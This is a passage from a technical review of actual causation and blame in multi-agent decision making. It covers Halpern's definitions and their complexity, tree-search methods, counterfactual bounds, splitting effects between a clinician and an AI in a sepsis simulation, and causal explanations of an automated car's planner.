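The experiment shows that the definitions often give different results in ordinary play, and that the difference can affect who gets the blame. It can't show which definition is right, because the definitions are judged by the two properties, which the new one was designed to satisfy. The argument for those properties still depends on the two puzzles. Someone who thinks the bodyguard did contribute to the death would take the same figures as a count of the new definition's errors.

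### Why causes are hard to find

The exhaustive search worked because the games were small. As noted earlier, even deciding whether a single event is an actual cause is NP-complete under Halpern's definition. To prove the hardness, he turns any logical formula with yes-or-no variables into a causal model in which one switch turns all the variables on. The switch is off, so the variables are off, and so is a light that needs both the switch to be on and the formula to be true. To show that the switch's being off is a cause of the light's being off, one turns the switch on and picks a contingency, which holds some of the variables at "off" while the others come on. Picking a contingency amounts to choosing which variables are true, so the switch's being off is a cause exactly if some choice makes the formula true. A fast general method for finding causes would therefore also be a fast method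 for the satisfiability problem, and nobody knows one.

If the candidate cause contains several events, one must also check that no smaller part of it would do. Halpern proved that the combined problem is complete for D^P, a class of problems that combine an NP question ("is there a witness?") with the opposite kind of question ("is there no witness for anything smaller?"). In *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014) showed that the 2005 version is harder still, one level higher in the hierarchy of complexity classes.

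Photographs are easier in this respect. Chockler and colleagues showed that when yes-or-no inputs feed directly into an output, only the second kind of question remains hard, because there is nothing in between to hold fixed. A process with many steps has many intermediate steps that could be held fixed. Computing responsibility takes more work than deciding whether something is a cause, because it requires finding the smallest contingency, not just any contingency. For models with only yes-or-no variables, Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman proved in *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* that a number of NP questions proportional to the logarithm of the model's size is enough. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove no such results for their own definition, but it also requires searching through sets of actions and checking that nothing smaller works.

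One response to such results is to use a satisfiability (SAT) solver. *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (2019) does this for Halpern's definition, but it only checks causes the user proposes. It also only handles yes-or-no variables, whereas a card player chooses among many cards and a traffic-light controller may choose among several signal plans.

Triantafyllou and Radanovic have traffic lights in mind as the application. Suppose a driver waits far too long at a junction. The controller there may have made a mistake, or controllers elsewhere may have sent it too much traffic several steps earlier. With dozens of junctions and steps, there are too many combinations of changes to try them all.

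### A tree search for responsibility

Triantafyllou and Radanovic's method, RA-MCTS, adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that many game-playing programs use to decide which moves are worth exploring. A path through their tree builds up a set of changes to the actual run:

1. Choose a step.
2. Choose an agent that acts at that step.
3. Choose an action for that agent, other than the one it would take anyway given the changes made so far.
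4. Either stop or go on to a later step and repeat.

When a path ends, the program checks whether the changes remove the outcome. If they do, it records them as a candidate and sorts them into cause and contingency by information state. Because the context is known, each path leads to exactly one result, and the program never has to revisit it.

The program also discards branches that can't improve the answer. Once it finds a set of changes that works, it skips all larger sets that contain the same actions, since they are not minimal. It doesn't check whether the set it found is itself minimal, because that would require checking all of its subsets. If it later finds a smaller set that works, it deletes the larger one and undoes its effect on the rest of the search.

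To decide where to look next, the program gives each finished path a score for every agent, namely the agent's m/k if the path is a candidate and 0 otherwise. One more score can reflect knowledge of the domain, such as how close the losing team came to winning. At each branching point, the program picks the option v with the highest value of

Q(v)/N(v) + C × √(ln N / N(v))

where Q(v) is the weighted total of past scores, N(v) is the number of visits to v, N is the number of visits to the branching point and C is a constant. The first term favours options that have done well, and the second favours those that have had few visits. The agents take turns: in each round, one agent's score gets half the weight and the domain score gets the other half.

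The tests used team Goofspiel and two trick-taking games, Euchre and Spades, with hands of various sizes. For each size, Triantafyllou and Radanovic took 50 games that the agents did not win and ran every method ten times on each game. For smaller hands, they could compare the results with the exact degrees of responsibility. For larger hands, they planted mistakes in the agents' play and calculated the minimum responsibility the agents must bear for them.

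RA-MCTS reached the target in every run of every configuration except Goofspiel with 13 cards, where it succeeded in 96 per cent of runs. In Euchre with ten cards, it needed at most 420,000 steps of simulated play, while an exhaustive search of a single game can take more than 10 billion. In Spades with ten cards, the figures were 350,000 and 6.2 billion.

These comparisons somewhat overstate the method's advantage. The billions are for finishing an exhaustive search, which proves that no better answer exists. RA-MCTS offers no such proof, and Triantafyllou and Radanovic knew that its answers were exact only because they had also done the exhaustive search. A brute-force search also tends to find the right answer long before it finishes. When Triantafyllou and Radanovic measured how soon it did so on their new tree, RA-MCTS needed about a fifth as many steps in one configuration and at least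 30 per cent fewer in several others. In one configuration, brute force was ahead for small budgets. All of these results depend on knowing the context. When the program had to infer it, the answers were sometimes wrong however long the search ran.

Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, describe practical algorithms for this kind of search as extremely scarce and say they know of no earlier one that finds the full set of causes under Halpern's definition. Their algorithm starts with single events and builds larger sets from the most promising ones, keeping only a limited number at each size. Keeping more makes the search more accurate but slower. The algorithm works for variables with more than two values and for models that involve chance, and it doesn't need the model's equations if a simulator can show what happens under an intervention. If the structure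 of the model is known, a second algorithm can split the search into smaller ones, and Reyd and colleagues prove that this loses no causes. The user has to supply a measure of how close each change comes to preventing the outcome, and has to design a new one for every domain. Because the algorithms follow Halpern's definition, a complete search of the second puzzle would return the bodyguard as well as the assassin.

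## A patient treated by a clinician and an AI: counterfactuals when chance plays a part

Researchers who simulate a card game can record every random draw, so they know the context and can work out exactly what a different bid would have led to. A hospital records a patient's treatments and their results, but not the chance factors that would have decided the result of another treatment.

### Three models that fit every trial

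Suppose that treatments A and B each save half of all patients. One patient receives A and dies. Whether B would have saved her depends on how chance links the two treatments, and at least three models are possible:

| Share of patients who | Shared fate | Independent | Opposite responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| survive under either treatment | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| survive only under A | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
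| survive only under B | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| die under either treatment | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| **Probability that B would have saved her** | **0** | **1/2** | **1** |

No trial, however large, can distinguish these models. Each patient gets one treatment, so the trial measures only the survival rates under A and under B, which are both one half in all three models. Statisticians call such a counterfactual "not identified", meaning that models can fit all possible data equally well and still give different answers.

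The range of answers is often smaller when the treatments differ. *WorldKernel* (2026) gives an example in which 70 per cent of patients do well with a treatment and 50 per cent do well without it. If the treatment harms no one, the probability that a treated patient who did well needed it is 0.286, because 20 of every 70 such patients owe their result to it. If the results with and without treatment are independent, the probability is 0.5. The highest value consistent with these figures is 0.714, in a model where the treatment helps everyone who needs it and harms some who don't.

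Another response is to treat the outcome as truly random, even when all its causes are fixed. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) uses models of this kind. In the counterfactual, a variable keeps its actual value if its causes are unchanged and gets a fresh draw if they differ. The answer for the patient is then 1/2, and trial data are enough to find it. But *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) notes that these models are meant to include every cause, and that the result doesn't extend to cases where a hidden factor influences both treatment and outcome. In medicine, much of what a model treats as chance is presumably the patient's unmeasured condition, which would have been the same under B.

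### Inferring the chance factors

If we do have a structural causal model, we can answer the question in three steps:

1. Infer the chance factors, by working out how probable each of their values is given what happened.
2. Intervene on the action.
3. Predict the result by solving the equations with the inferred factors.

In the model of opposite responses, for example, a patient who died under A must be one of those whom only B saves. That patient would certainly have survived if the treatment had been set to B.

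In a process with many steps, the inference covers the chance factors at every step. The result, a same-chance counterfactual, matches the actual run up to the changed action and afterwards keeps what was inferred about those factors from the actual run. A fresh re-run would draw new values for them from the changed step onwards.

Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that as a counterfactual run drifts away from the actual one, the actual run may stop having any influence on it. The counterfactual prediction can then end up the same as an interventional one. A patient's reaction to a drug on day five is little evidence of how she would have reacted that day in a quite different condition. Kazemi and colleagues therefore restrict the search for better actions to runs that the observed one still informs, which can exclude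 some of the best actions.

Same-chance counterfactuals and fresh re-runs also agree on average. Oberst and Sontag (2019) prove in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* that the counterfactual results, averaged over all the runs one might observe, equal the expected result of applying the new policy. All three models in the table therefore agree on how many patients B saves and disagree only about which ones. This disagreement doesn't matter to a hospital choosing between A and B, but it does matter to a malpractice court that has to decide whether a particular patient would have lived.

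### Assumptions that pick a model

Oberst and Sontag illustrate the problem with four possible next states, whose probabilities depend on the action:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Alternative action | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The process went to state 2. One mechanism that produces these probabilities draws a number between 0 and 1 and lays the states end to end along that range, in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. Under the action taken, state 2 covers the stretch from 0.25 to 0.5, so the number must have fallen there. Under the alternative action, state 3 covers that stretch, so the process would have gone to state 3. If we lay the states out in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, it would have gone to state 4 instead. Both mechanisms produce the probabilities in both rows of the table.

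State 3 is a strange answer, since the alternative action makes it less likely and leaves state 2 just as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag exclude such answers with a condition called counterfactual stability. If the actual outcome was i, the counterfactual outcome can be a different outcome j only if

p′(j)/p(j) > p′(i)/p(i)

where p is the probability under the action taken and p′ the probability under the alternative. For state 2 the ratio is 1. For state 3 it is 0.83, which rules it out, and for state 4 it is 2.5.

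In this example, counterfactual stability alone allows any probability from 0 to 1 that the process would have gone to state 4. Oberst and Sontag therefore choose the Gumbel-max model, which satisfies counterfactual stability. Each possible state gets a score, which is the logarithm of its probability plus a random draw from the Gumbel distribution, and the state with the highest score occurs. To compute a counterfactual, one samples draws under which the actual state has the highest score, then keeps those draws and replaces the original probabilities with the counterfactual ones. In the example, this gives state 2 with probability 0.77 and state 4 with probability 0.23. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data can distinguish their model from others that produce the same probabilities.

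Triantafyllou's group uses a different assumption, noise monotonicity, introduced in *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023). The analyst ranks the possible values of each variable and assumes that a higher value of the chance factor never leads to a lower-ranked result. This works like laying the states end to end, so the answer depends on the ranking. With the ranking 1, 2, 3, 4, the process would have gone to state 3, the answer that counterfactual stability was designed to exclude.

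The two assumptions agree when there are only two outcomes. For treatments A and B, both select the model of shared fate, so B would not have saved the patient. That may be reasonable for two similar drugs, but the model of opposite responses seems closer to the truth for two antibiotics that kill different bacteria.

A wrong counterfactual can still be useful, as Oberst and Sontag show with simulated cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They recorded 1,000 simulated patients treated under a good policy and hid two variables, blood glucose and diabetes. They then learned a model of the patients and a new treatment policy from the remaining data. Standard evaluation methods rated the new policy above the old one, although it was much worse. The counterfactuals were just as optimistic, but they could be checked patient by patient. In about 10 per cent of cases, a patient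 who had died would supposedly have lived under the new policy. In one such case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, which a doctor would notice from the chart.

### Bounds instead of a single answer

One can also avoid choosing a model and calculate the range of answers that all compatible models allow. Let p be the probability of what actually happened under the action taken, and q the probability of some outcome under the alternative action. With no further assumptions, the counterfactual probability of that outcome lies between

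max(0, (q − (1 − p))/p) and min(1, q/p)

For the patient who died under A, p and q are both 1/2 and the range is 0 to 1, so the bounds rule nothing out. The bounds are much tighter when the actual event was nearly certain. With p = 0.95 and q = 0.5, the range is 0.47 to 0.53, because we learn little about how chance played out from an event that almost always happens.

*Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives formulas for such bounds when the treatment and outcome can take many values, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses incomplete causal knowledge to tighten the bounds. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) covers processes with many steps. It derives exact formulas for the bounds at each step, which replace an optimisation problem that grows exponentially with the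 size of the process.

Wide bounds soon become useless over many steps, so Lally and colleagues add two assumptions, counterfactual stability and counterfactual monotonicity. Monotonicity requires that the outcome that occurred is at least as likely in the counterfactual as it would ordinarily be, and that an outcome that was possible but did not occur is no more likely than it would ordinarily be. The Gumbel-max model can violate monotonicity. In one of their examples, it raises the probability of a state that could have occurred but didn't from 0.6 to 0.65.

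In their tests, the average width of the bounds was 0.08 in a fairly predictable grid world, 0.14 in a sepsis simulator and 0.55 in a more random grid world. Without the assumptions, the third figure would have been 0.65, and the first two would have changed little. These widths are for single steps, so the uncertainty about a whole run can be much larger.

Lally and colleagues then look for the policy with the best worst-case result within the bounds. In all five test environments, this policy had a better worst-case result than one based on the Gumbel-max model, as expected, since only their method optimises the worst case. When they instead averaged results over sampled models, the Gumbel-max policy did better on one run that had ended in a patient's death.

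All of this assumes the transition probabilities are known. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026), by the same three researchers, also allows for errors in estimating them from data. The researchers look for the smallest number of changed actions that is guaranteed to bring the expected result up to a chosen level in every compatible model, and describe this as a robust analogue of an actual cause. The Gumbel-max model often gave too small a number. The smallest set of changes also depends on which better outcome is wanted. In one grid-world run that ended in a fire, changing one action avoided the fire in most counterfactual runs, but reaching the goal took two changes.

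### An override at step 10

In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) study a simulated sepsis patient treated by a clinician and an AI. In each round, the AI recommends one of eight treatments, and the clinician either accepts it or overrides it with another. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or is discharged earlier.

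In one run, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of antibiotics and mechanical ventilation at step 10, and treatment later failed. Triantafyllou and colleagues estimate that if the clinician had replaced the ventilation with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. They assume noise monotonicity and use 100 samples of the chance factors, so sampling error alone is about 0.04. Each sample is one context that fits the run, and the clinician's decision passes the but-for test in about 82 per cent of these contexts.

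The difference that a changed action makes to the expected outcome of a run is its total counterfactual effect:

total effect = (expected outcome with the changed action, given the actual run) − (actual outcome)

With success as 1 and failure as 0, the effect here is 0.82 − 0. The number doesn't reveal how the override would have helped. The vasopressors might have improved the patient's condition directly, or the override might have led the clinician and the AI to choose better treatments later. To separate these, Triantafyllou and colleagues combine the action at step 10 from one run with the later actions from another:

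| Action at step 10 | Later actions | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| accept (actual) | as they were | 0 |
| override | as they would be after an override | 0.82 |
| accept (actual) | as they would be after an override | 0.374 |
| override | as they were | x |

The third row gives the total agent-specific effect, the part that passes through the agents' later actions. Even with the original treatment at step 10, those later actions would have saved the patient with probability 0.374. The fourth row gives the state-specific effect, in which the override changes the patient's condition but the agents don't react.

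These two parts don't generally add up to the total. Suppose that a drug works only if the clinician also reduces another dose later, and that reducing the dose does nothing without the drug. Each part is then 0, although the total effect is 1. If either change alone were enough to save the patient, each part would be 1 and the total would still be 1. The match and the lightning raise the same difficulty.

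Triantafyllou and colleagues solve this by measuring the state's part from the other end. They start from the run with the override and all its consequences, and undo only the override itself. The probability of success falls from 0.82 to 0.374, so this reverse state-specific effect is −0.446. Their theorem is

total effect = total agent-specific effect − reverse state-specific effect

or here, 0.82 = 0.374 + 0.446. The proof adds and subtracts the value in the third row. By this count, 45.6 per cent of the effect passes through later actions and 54.4 per cent through the patient's state.

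The split depends on the order of the changes. The theorem changes the later actions first, then the action at step 10. The opposite order would give x to the state and 0.82 − x to the agents. In the example of the drug and the reduced dose, the theorem's order assigns the whole effect to the state, while the opposite order assigns it all to the agents. Both splits sum to the total effect, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

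### A planner, two workers and a green object

The simple sum fails badly in one case from a second experiment. Two software agents fetch objects in a grid world, following instructions from a planner, a language model from Meta's Llama family. The planner has told both agents to fetch and deliver pink objects. Triantafyllou and colleagues intervene so that the second agent picks up a green object instead, and the planner then sends that agent to the green delivery point.

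The agent pays a random penalty in each coloured cell on its route, and the penalty is much smaller if its object has the same colour. From the published reward table, the average cost of the four coloured cells on each route is:

| Object | Route | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| pink | pink | 60 |
| green | green | 40 |
| pink | green | 160 |
| green | pink | 200 |

In the actual run, the agent was unlucky and lost 100. In the published example, switching both object and route raises the team's total from 183.2 to 199.0. But switching only one of them lowers the total, so the agent-specific and state-specific effects are both negative and can't add up to the gain from switching both.

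### Dividing the parts among agents and states

To divide the agents' part further, Triantafyllou and colleagues let only some of the agents respond to the changed action, while the others repeat what they actually did. This gives the agent-specific effect of the responding group. The agents' individual effects need not add up to their joint effect, so the researchers use the Shapley value to divide the joint effect among the agents, adding them to the responding group one at a time.

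An agent that responds takes the actions it would have taken in the full counterfactual run. The older method of path-specific effects instead blocks some causal paths and leaves others open. Suppose the clinician ignores the AI's recommendations but takes over whenever the patient's condition is critical. A change in the AI's treatment could still affect the clinician by making the patient worse. *Agent-Specific Effects* shows that the natural path-specific measure is always zero in this case, because it blocks the change in the patient's condition that the clinician would have reacted to.

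The method has a drawback in the grid world, where it gives the second agent the agents' entire share of the effect. The first agent gets nothing because it doesn't react to the green object. The planner also gets nothing, even though it reacted by sending the second agent to a different place. This is because the method sets each agent's later actions directly, so the second agent takes the green route whether or not the planner tells it to. When the researchers instead changed the planner's original instruction to "pickup green", the total effect was the same, but all of it passed through the second agent's response. An agent that only gives instructions can therefore never get a share for its responses, however much the others depend on it.

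The state's part is divided by a different principle, based on uncertainty. The method asks how much more precisely one could predict the reverse state-specific effect after learning the chance factors at a given step. Each step then gets

share of step k = (reduction in variance from learning the chance factors at k) ÷ (total variance) × (reverse state-specific effect)

For the sepsis patient, almost the whole amount goes to step 13, three steps after the override. This identifies when chance determined the outcome, which may not be when the treatment took effect. If every step were deterministic, there would be no variance to divide, so every step would get zero even if the treatment had saved the patient.

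### Tests on 600 failed treatments

Triantafyllou and colleagues next simulated 600 failed treatments and tried every alternative action in them. They kept the 8,728 alternatives with a total effect of at least 0.8. The separate effects of the clinician and the AI did not add up to their joint effect, with discrepancies of up to 95 per cent, whereas the Shapley shares add up to it by definition.

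The researchers also varied the clinician's trust in the AI, using a parameter that controls how often the clinician overrides it. As trust rose, the clinician's average share of the effect fell and the AI's rose. With complete trust, the clinician's share was zero, because a clinician who never overrides the AI has no later influence on the treatment. This result is sensible and checks that the method behaves as intended, but it isn't evidence that the shares are correct.

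They examined how the effect was divided among states for 437 alternatives whose effect was large enough and uncertain enough. In most runs, a few states received nearly all of the effect, regardless of how many steps remained.

These results assume noise monotonicity. Triantafyllou and colleagues built the grid world to satisfy this assumption, and their estimates there matched the true values. They don't know the true causal model for the sepsis simulator, so they repeated the tests with five other randomly chosen rankings of the outcomes and found similar overall patterns. That supports the averages over thousands of actions, but the figures for a single patient could still change with the ranking. They suggest using bounds in such cases, and accept that the parts would then no longer add up exactly.

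### How much of the blame is the clinician's?

Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that their method could help assign blame. Accounts of blame often consider what a person could have foreseen. A clinician might be expected to predict how a treatment affects the patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI will respond to it. They say the clinician would then get 73.5 per cent of the blame for the override at step 10, rather than all of it.

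The figure comes from removing the AI's share. The following amounts are worked back from the published percentages:

| Part of the effect | Probability | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's state | 0.446 | 54.4% |
| AI's later responses | about 0.217 | 26.5% |
| Clinician's later responses | about 0.157 | 19.1% |

The clinician's share is the first and last of these, which add up to 73.5 per cent. This assumes that clinicians can foresee their own later decisions, even though some would be reactions to recommendations they can't foresee. A different order of changes in the theorem, or a different choice of ranking, could also shift the percentages.

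The remaining 26.5 per cent is a reduction in the clinician's blame, to account for consequences that the clinician could not have predicted. It is not blame assigned to the AI. The AI had recommended the failed treatment, but the calculation doesn't assess that recommendation.

Hindsight is a more serious problem. The probability of 0.82 is calculated given that the treatment failed, which the clinician couldn't have known at step 10. A fair assessment of the decision also needs each treatment's probability of success, judged from the patient's condition at the time. Probabilities calculated before and after the outcome can differ greatly. In the model of opposite responses, treatment B would certainly have saved the patient who died, yet a doctor choosing between A and B had no reason to prefer either.

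## A car that stops behind a truck: causes inside one planner, and what people make of them

One can also explain a decision without knowing how it turned out. Suppose an automated car has been standing behind a truck for some time, and a passenger wants to know why. The car may be waiting for the truck to move or for a chance to overtake, or it may have a technical problem. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) start from this example in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* and look for causes in the calculation that selected the car's action, rather than in the events that followed.

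In the poisoning puzzles, actions caused a death. Here the outcome to explain is the car's action, and the possible causes are the quantities its planning program worked with. The method can therefore help explain why the car waited instead of overtaking, but it can't explain why a car that did overtake met an oncoming vehicle on that occasion.

### What the planner calculates

The planner uses a Markov decision process, a simpler relative of the model behind the card game, with one agent that always knows the current state. For each action, the model gives the probability of every possible next state and a reward, a number that expresses how good or bad the step is. The value of a state is the total reward that the planner can expect from there on if it always acts as well as possible:

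V(s) = max over actions a of Σ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. T is the probability of reaching s′, R is the reward for doing so, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The planner picks the action with the highest sum.

Nashed and colleagues turn this calculation into a structural causal model, with a variable for each T, R and V and one for each choice of action in each state. With this model, one can work out what the car would do in the same situation if its rewards or probabilities were different. A second, smaller model covers features of the current state, such as the car's lane or its distance from the truck, and is used to work out what the car would do in a different situation under the same policy. A technical fault can appear as a cause only if the planner's state includes it.

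### Four steps from question to answer

According to Nashed and colleagues, a system that explains its actions has to do four things:

1. Determine the question and its contrast, such as "Why did the car wait and not overtake?"
2. Find the causes of the choice.
3. Select the causes to mention.
4. Put them into words or pictures.

Their work is mainly about the second step, with some results on the third. They assume the question is known and produce the answer by filling in a sentence template.

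In their formal test, the contrast makes no difference if the policy always picks the same action in a given state. The event they analyse is that the car waits and does not overtake, so any change that makes the car do something other than wait removes the event, even if the car turns into a side street instead of overtaking. This is not a problem when waiting and overtaking are the only options.

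### To wait or to overtake

A reward and a probability can both be causes of the same choice, as in this invented example. Suppose waiting has a reward of −2 because it takes time. Overtaking succeeds with probability 0.9, for a reward of 10, and otherwise leads to a near miss with a reward of −200. The expected reward of overtaking is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, which is lower than −2, so the planner waits.

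To find causes, we also need a list of alternative values. Let the penalty be 200, 150 or 100 for a near miss and 2 or 8 for waiting, and let the probability of a near miss be 5, 10 or 20 per cent.

| Change | Waiting | Overtaking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −2 | −11 | wait |
| near-miss penalty 150 | −2 | −6 | wait |
| near-miss penalty 100 | −2 | −1 | overtake |
| waiting costs 8 | −8 | −11 | wait |
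| waiting costs 8, near-miss penalty 150 | −8 | −6 | overtake |
| near-miss probability 5% | −2 | −0.5 | overtake |
| near-miss probability 20% | −2 | −32 | wait |

The penalty passes the but-for test, because the car would have overtaken if the penalty had been 100. The probability passes it too, because the car would have overtaken if a near miss had been half as likely. Both answers to the passenger's question are correct, and the one she hears depends on which kind of variable the analyst allows:

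| Kind of variable | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| state feature | The car waited because the truck blocks its view of the oncoming lane. |
| reward | The car waited because a near miss carries a heavy penalty. |
| transition probability | The car waited because overtaking has a one-in-ten chance of a near miss. |
| future state | The car waited because the truck will probably move off soon. |

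The first explanation assumes a policy of overtaking whenever the view is clear, and the last assumes a planner that looks more than one step ahead. If a neural network drives the car, usually only the first kind of explanation is available, because the network doesn't represent its rewards and probabilities in a form that people can read and change.

### Layered causal graphs

In a real planner, the value of the current state depends on the values of many later states, which depend on states later still. Nashed and colleagues represent these dependencies in a causal graph whose variables form layers, with every arrow leading from one layer to the next. The candidate causes are in the first layer and the choice of action is in the last. The arrows run from the distant future towards the present because the planner values the current state by what may come later.

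The layers make an exact search possible. The algorithm finds which variables in the layer next to the action cause the action, then which variables one layer further back cause those, and so on until it reaches the candidates' layer. All candidates must be in the same layer, so one search can't test a reward in the next step together with one several steps later.

Planning problems often contain loops, since a car may be behind the same truck now and a minute later. If the planner looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, making a separate copy of each state for each step removes the loops. Nashed and colleagues prove that the resulting graph preserves the cause-and-effect relationships in the planner's reasoning, so the method is exact apart from any rounding of rewards and probabilities to a finite list of values. For a planner with no fixed horizon, they cut the graph off after a chosen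 number of steps and keep only the arrows that lead from farther states to nearer ones, so the causes they find are causes in a simplified version of the planner. The graph for state features has only three layers (features, state, action), so it needs no such cuts.

### Scoring causes with Mean RESP

A planner may have hundreds of rewards and probabilities that pass some version of the test, so the analyst needs a way to rank them. Nashed and colleagues' algorithm, Mean RESP, gives each candidate a score based on the degree of responsibility. For a candidate X, which may be one variable or several, it works as follows:

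1. Take a contingency of size b, meaning b other variables with a value for each. Start with b = 0.
2. Check whether the contingency, or any part of it, changes the action by itself. If so, it counts as 0.
3. Otherwise, keep the contingency in place and try the other values of X. Record how many of them change the action, as a share of all the values that X can take.
4. Average these shares over all contingencies of size b and divide by 1 + b.
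5. If the result is 0, repeat with a larger b. Otherwise, stop.

In the overtaking example, one of the three possible near-miss penalties changes the action without any contingency, so the penalty scores 1/3. The probability of a near miss also scores 1/3 if it is the only variable allowed to change. The cost of waiting affects the action only if the penalty is 150, so one of the three possible penalties works as a contingency. With that penalty, one of the two waiting costs changes the action. The cost of waiting therefore scores 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12, where the last factor is 1/(1 + b).

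The cost of waiting counts as a cause only because Mean RESP uses Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the penalty would have to stay at its actual value of 200, and the cost of waiting would be neither a cause nor part of one.

The scores also depend on the list of alternatives. Adding a penalty of 0 to the list raises the penalty's score from 1/3 to 1/2 without changing the planner. Nashed and colleagues describe other versions, including one that averages over contingencies of every size, and say that no basic principle favours one version over another.

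For larger models, a second version of Mean RESP samples candidates, contingencies and values. It never reports a false cause, because it counts only changes it has found. It can miss a cause, but the probability of missing one after n samples is at most (1 − ρ)ⁿ, where ρ is the candidate's true score. For a weak cause with a score of 0.05, this bound is about 8 per cent after 50 samples.

### A robot with four goals

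Nashed and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot in a grid that must reach one of four goals before it breaks down. At one junction it can go left or right. Left leads to goal 2 with probability 0.6 and otherwise to goal 1. Right leads almost certainly to goal 3, with a 1 per cent chance of goal 4. The robot goes left in all of the following cases:

| Variables allowed | Rewards at goals 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Reward for a repair | Causes, with scores |
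|---|---|---|---|
| rewards | 80, −50, −40, 100 | −1 | goal 1 (0.30), goal 3 (0.55) |
| rewards | 80, −50, −40, 100 | 2 | goal 3 (0.55) |
| probabilities | 80, −50, −40, 100 | −1 | right (0.66), left (0.56) |
| probabilities | 80, 80, 70, 100 | −1 | right (0.66) |

If we ignore the small penalty for each step, going left in the first case is worth 0.4 × 80 − 0.6 × 50 = 2, and going right is worth 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 40 = −38.6. A much lower reward at goal 1 or a higher one at goal 3 would reverse the choice. The reward at goal 4 is not a cause, because it is already 100, the highest value the analysis allows. If the limit were 5,000, it would be a cause, because even a 1 per cent chance of that reward would make going right better.

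In the last case, both goals on the left have a reward of 80. The probability of reaching one or the other no longer matters, so it is no longer part of the explanation.

The second case is the most useful to a developer. When a repair earns a reward of 2, the robot can collect it repeatedly at a service point and never visits goal 1, so goal 1 is missing from the list of causes. Nashed and colleagues take this as a sign that the designer may have misspecified the objective.

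### How different are the Shapley scores?

Without the factor 1/(1 + b), the sampled version of Mean RESP would be an estimate of the Shapley value. The factor gives less weight to alternatives that differ from the actual situation in many respects.

To test how much the choice of method matters, Nashed and colleagues scored state features in three ways on 60 randomly chosen states in each of four environments: a lunar lander, a taxi, blackjack and motorway driving. They used a Shapley-based method, and Mean RESP under both Halpern and Pearl's original definition and their updated one. The two versions of Mean RESP sometimes agreed less with each other than with the Shapley scores. On average, the choice of method changed about 10 to 20 per cent of the top-ranked features, which may be the only ones an explanation mentions.

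These figures measure only agreement, and no one knows the correct ranking, so they can't show that Mean RESP is better than a Shapley-based method. They show that the choice between two definitions of a cause can matter as much as the choice between causes and Shapley values. The causal model has a clearer advantage in that it covers rewards and probabilities, which a Shapley analysis of a neural network policy can't cover.

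### Seven explanations of a lane change

Nashed and colleagues then ran two studies with people. In the first, about 200 participants recruited online watched three short clips of a simulated car on a motorway. After each clip, they ranked seven explanations of what the car had just done by how well each would help someone understand its behaviour. An earlier version of the work, *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2022), gives the number of participants as 189, all from the United States and Canada.

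Four of the explanations came from the causal framework, one for each kind of variable. The other three came from older heuristic methods, which dealt with state features, rewards and probabilities respectively. All seven had the same form: "The car did this because of that." The ranking was:

1. causal explanations from state features and from future states, tied
2. the heuristic explanation from state features
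3. causal explanations from rewards and from probabilities, tied
4. the heuristic explanation from rewards
5. the heuristic explanation from probabilities

The differences between these ranks were statistically significant, and participants preferred the causal explanation for every kind of variable that also had a heuristic one. One example may show why. In the heuristic explanation, the car moved right because it had been in the left lane. The causal explanation also included the estimated two seconds to a collision in the left lane and the fact that the right lane was empty.

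The second explanation describes the planner more accurately, but it is also longer and more informative. The study doesn't separate these qualities, so it can't show that participants valued the causal analysis itself. It also covers only three driving situations.

The kind of information mattered more than the method. The heuristic explanation based on state features ranked above two causal ones, presumably because people find lanes and distances easier to follow than rewards and probabilities. When Nashed and colleagues compared the four kinds directly, state features also ranked above future states. That result is less certain because they counted each participant's best rank for each kind, and state features had two entries while future states had one.

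The explanations from future states are also less causal than their label suggests. Nashed and colleagues selected the future states by how much each contributed to the value of the chosen course. They call this measure a heuristic, and it involves no but-for test. For the waiting car, it covers only what may follow from waiting, not what would have followed from overtaking.

### Passengers and drivers

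The second study, also with about 200 participants, tested whether people want different explanations when they have control of the car. Nashed and colleagues told one group that they were passengers who could not intervene, and the other that they were drivers who could press a key at any time to signal that they wanted to take over. After each clip, participants saw one explanation and rated on five-point scales how it affected their trust and understanding, and whether it was necessary. All explanations came from the causal framework, with equal numbers of each of the four kinds.

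The two groups gave significantly different ratings only to explanations from future states (p = 0.005). The evidence of a difference was inconclusive for explanations from rewards (p = 0.06). The most common answer overall was "somewhat agree". Ratings of trust, understanding and necessity were positively correlated (0.64 to 0.69). Neither study found differences by age, gender or how often participants drove.

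This study had no group without explanations and none with deliberately false ones, so it can't show whether a correct explanation increases trust more than a plausible but wrong one. Nashed and colleagues mention two other limits, that people's reports of their own trust are unreliable and that the simulated driving was not very realistic.

### A language model that questions a simulator

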